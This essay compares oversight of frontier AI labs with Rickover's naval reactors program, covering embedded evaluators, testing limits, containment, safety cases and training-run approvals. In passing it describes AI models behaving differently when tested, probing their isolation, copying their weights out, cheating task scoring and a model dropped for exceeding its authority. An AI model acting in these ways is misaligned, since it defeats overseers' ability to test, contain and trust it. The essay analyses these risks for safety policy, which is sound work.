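In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

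On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against the company. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behavior, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce has only six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses internally.

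| | Rickover's field office | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A handful to 68 | 6 | 6, for four months |
| Conversations with employees | Part of the daily job | Anthropic encourages them | Approved employees; the company must know about others |
| Who gets the findings | Rickover | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Power to stop work | Direct at Shippingport, mostly persuasion at shipyards | None announced | None announced |

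Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor at OpenAI can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Rickover read copies of his own staff's letters every day for the same reason an assessor would want to read OpenAI's messages.

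Even short visits have been useful. METR lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' agents and found new vulnerabilities both times. But the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missed key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Staff at a permanent field office would have had months to learn how the systems worked before anything went wrong.

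The companies also choose their own inspectors. Rickover kept his representatives at a distance from the contractors, and would not even let their dogs make friends with the contractors' dogs. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, by contrast, was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

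Representatives paid by the government would not have that conflict and could have a legal right to enter. They could also compare contractors. The companies discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Naval Reactors, by contrast, got much of its value from noticing a fault on one ship and correcting it on all the others. On-site presence may be the easiest element to copy, if the program can find people who understand what they see.

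### What would a worst credible case be?

A naval engineer can calculate how a core's power will change as its water heats up, because the same physics applies to every core, but nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) how the model will act in a new situation.

Testing cannot fill the gap completely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a capable model's possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is safe. The formula for accident-free reactor-years shows how weak even a clean result would be:

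- Suppose a model completes 3 million independent test tasks without a dangerous failure.
- The 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000,000, or one in a million.
- If its users then give it a billion tasks, that limit allows for 1,000 dangerous failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a pump, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

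Designers can instead assume the worst about the model and limit what it can reach. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (the model's tendency to do what its developers intend) to prevent harm. It therefore thinks frontier models should be trained with no live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. This is conservative design in Rickover's sense because it leaves a margin for behavior nobody has foreseen.

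But a reactor's containment has to withstand a pressure that engineers can calculate, whereas an AI model may search for weaknesses in its isolation. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out, which is sensible, but a more capable model may find a route they missed. The rule about margins applies better to the computers around the model than to the model itself, and nobody knows how large the margin should be.

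### What would a prototype be?

An AI program has three possible substitutes for a full-size prototype like the one in Idaho:

- **A smaller model** trained in the same way is cheap and less dangerous, but it may lack the abilities that make the large one risky.
- **A checkpoint** from partway through the large run resembles the final model more closely, but later training can change its behavior.
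- **The finished model in limited use** is the real thing. If it is dangerous, however, the test is dangerous too.

OpenAI has used versions of the first and third. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest reinforcement learning run while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a month earlier, describes how the company gave some employees limited access to a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

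Rickover wanted much the same from a prototype, so the idea carries over. But it is hard to find a test environment for a model that is as isolated as the Idaho desert. A model that cannot reach real websites or real colleagues is safer to study, but there are fewer chances to see how it would treat them.

### Can a safety case be objective quality evidence?

A safety case, like the one for the Nimrod, covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A reactor's context is narrow because it will drive one class of ship. A general-purpose model may write software and also give medical advice, so its safety case has to cover far more.

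OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

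Some of the evidence could meet the SUBSAFE standard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for instance in accounts where data can be written only once. An auditor could use such records to check which data went into a run, what the agents did, who approved a change and whether anyone answered an alarm. Missing records could stop certification, as a missing form for a bolt does for a submarine.

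Developers cannot yet use a safety case to certify that an AI model will not work against them. The shipyard that inspected Thresher's brazed joints had a numerical standard and an ultrasonic test to check the joints against it, but alignment has no accepted equivalent of either. The test results in a safety case can only make the claim more or less believable.

Independent reviewers can still expose a bad argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems doing AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. METR criticized the sample size and wording of a survey about model use that part of the argument relied on. Naval practice requires such independent checks, but they seem rare in published research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent check of its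 main claim, though the sample was small and only one person coded the papers.

### Months per model and copies without limit

Frontier AI models change much faster than naval reactors. The Navy expects a 22-year gap between its latest submarine reactor plant and the next one. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but dropped it because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within its authority. A field representative who spent two years as an assistant, as Rickover required, might see a dozen models released and replaced before taking charge.

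A state program could slow this down, since it would have no quarterly results to report. The companies have already accepted some delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks. But Rickover could hold back a reactor without much fear that another country would gain a decisive lead, while the director of an AI program would hear that objection at every review.

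Fast development has one advantage for safety. The Navy would need centuries more of accident-free operation to prove from experience alone that its reactors are safe. AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once and observe close calls within days, so a program that recorded them honestly could learn much sooner whether a new safeguard had helped.

Harm from AI could also spread differently. A reactor stays in its hull, and even a terrible accident would mainly affect one harbor and the area downwind. Software can be copied, and every copy has the same defects. A developer that still controls all the copies can correct them or switch them off within hours, while replacing a bad valve across the fleet could take years. But if someone steals the weights, or a model copies itself to an outside computer, no director can order that copy to shut down. A state program would therefore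 need stricter rules about where the weights can go than the Navy has for ships, and those rules would have to be in place before training starts, because a dangerous model could escape before its release.

### What classification would do

Classifying frontier models could protect the weights and keep descriptions of security holes away from people who would exploit them. Government inspectors with clearances could also see material that Anthropic keeps from METR, such as model architecture. The inspectors don't compete with the companies, so trade secrets would be a weaker excuse for refusing them access.

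Classification would end most of the public checking that now exists. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, and can publicly dispute a redaction. Under classification, an evaluator who did that could go to prison. Hatz describes a 2021 study of early nuclear policy by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberation and undermine the trust needed for cooperation.

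UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators keep inside the largest banks. Bank inspectors' reports are mostly confidential, but their agencies can issue binding orders. METR can publish its findings but has no power to issue orders. A classified program would need the banking arrangement, with cleared inspectors from outside the program who have the legal power to stop a training run and a duty to tell Congress when they disagree with the director. Naval Reactors has no such inspectors, so it would be a mistake to copy it on this point.

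### A request to start a large training run

Suppose a contractor wants to spend three months on reinforcement learning to make a new model better at long computer tasks, using more computing power than any earlier run. Under rules adapted from the Navy's, the request might need these approvals:

| Who approves | Evidence required | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's research chief | Purpose, size, data and all incidents in earlier runs | Incidents nobody noticed |
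| Headquarters engineer for training tasks | Sampled tasks, and proof that cheating loses points | Cheating that the scoring misses |
| Headquarters engineer for containment | Network tests and attempted breakouts by existing models | Routes only the new model could find |
| Headquarters engineer for monitoring | Share of planted misbehavior caught, and how fast | Misbehavior nobody thought to plant |
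| Headquarters engineer for model behavior | Results from smaller runs and earlier checkpoints | Whether the larger model will behave the same way |
| Field representative | Inspection of the installed system and the night shift | How the model will behave |
| Independent reviewers | Their own repeats of selected tests | Anything the tests themselves miss |
| Director | All of the above, with every written objection | |

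Most of these approvals rest on evidence that somebody can inspect. The fifth lacks such evidence, because the engineer has to predict how a model more capable than any that exists will behave. The later approvals depend on the same prediction, so they cannot make up for the missing evidence.

Engineers starting a new reactor also do something for the first time, but they withdraw the control rods in steps and measure the neutrons after each one, so they can tell when the reactor is about to become critical. OpenAI has proposed basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. More importantly, a measure of capability does not show what the model will use its capability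 for.

The director could refuse the request, approve a smaller run, or approve the full run with stopping points. Training would halt at each stopping point until the engineers had tested the latest checkpoint and the director had signed again. In the approval, the director should state plainly which risk nobody could measure and explain the decision to accept it, rather than certify that the run is safe.

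The program would also need a rule for responding to alarms. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, its teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security. A fast agent can do a lot in that hour, while a needless pause wastes only computer time, so a naval-style rule would require staff to stop the run first and investigate afterward.

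### Rituals without a basis

Eight signatures could make people more confident without making the run any safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody considers how they lead to safe outcomes. The Nimrod's safety case was such a ritual. Naval-style paperwork might create more false confidence than ordinary paperwork, because the Navy's reputation would come with it.

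Kroll and colleagues think AI developers have a great deal to learn from past disasters, especially about rushed work, poor incentives and managers who don't want bad news. They don't conclude that AI is too new for older safety methods, but they object to copying the forms of those methods while ignoring the organization around them.

A defender of the naval model could reply that Rickover's engineers had no engineering codes for a submarine reactor either. They tested the materials and wrote specifications from the results. AI engineers could do the same, starting with rough rules and tightening them after each failure.

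This reply is right about the method but too hopeful about the timing. Rickover's engineers could measure how much a metal corroded in hot water, and the result would still hold the next year. AI engineers are still working out what to measure, and a new model may make an old result worthless. Until they have better measurements, a state program should treat each borrowed practice as an experiment. It could hide known faults in a proposed run and count how many the reviewers find. It should also track whether its reviews ever delay anything, because reviews that never do may not be working.
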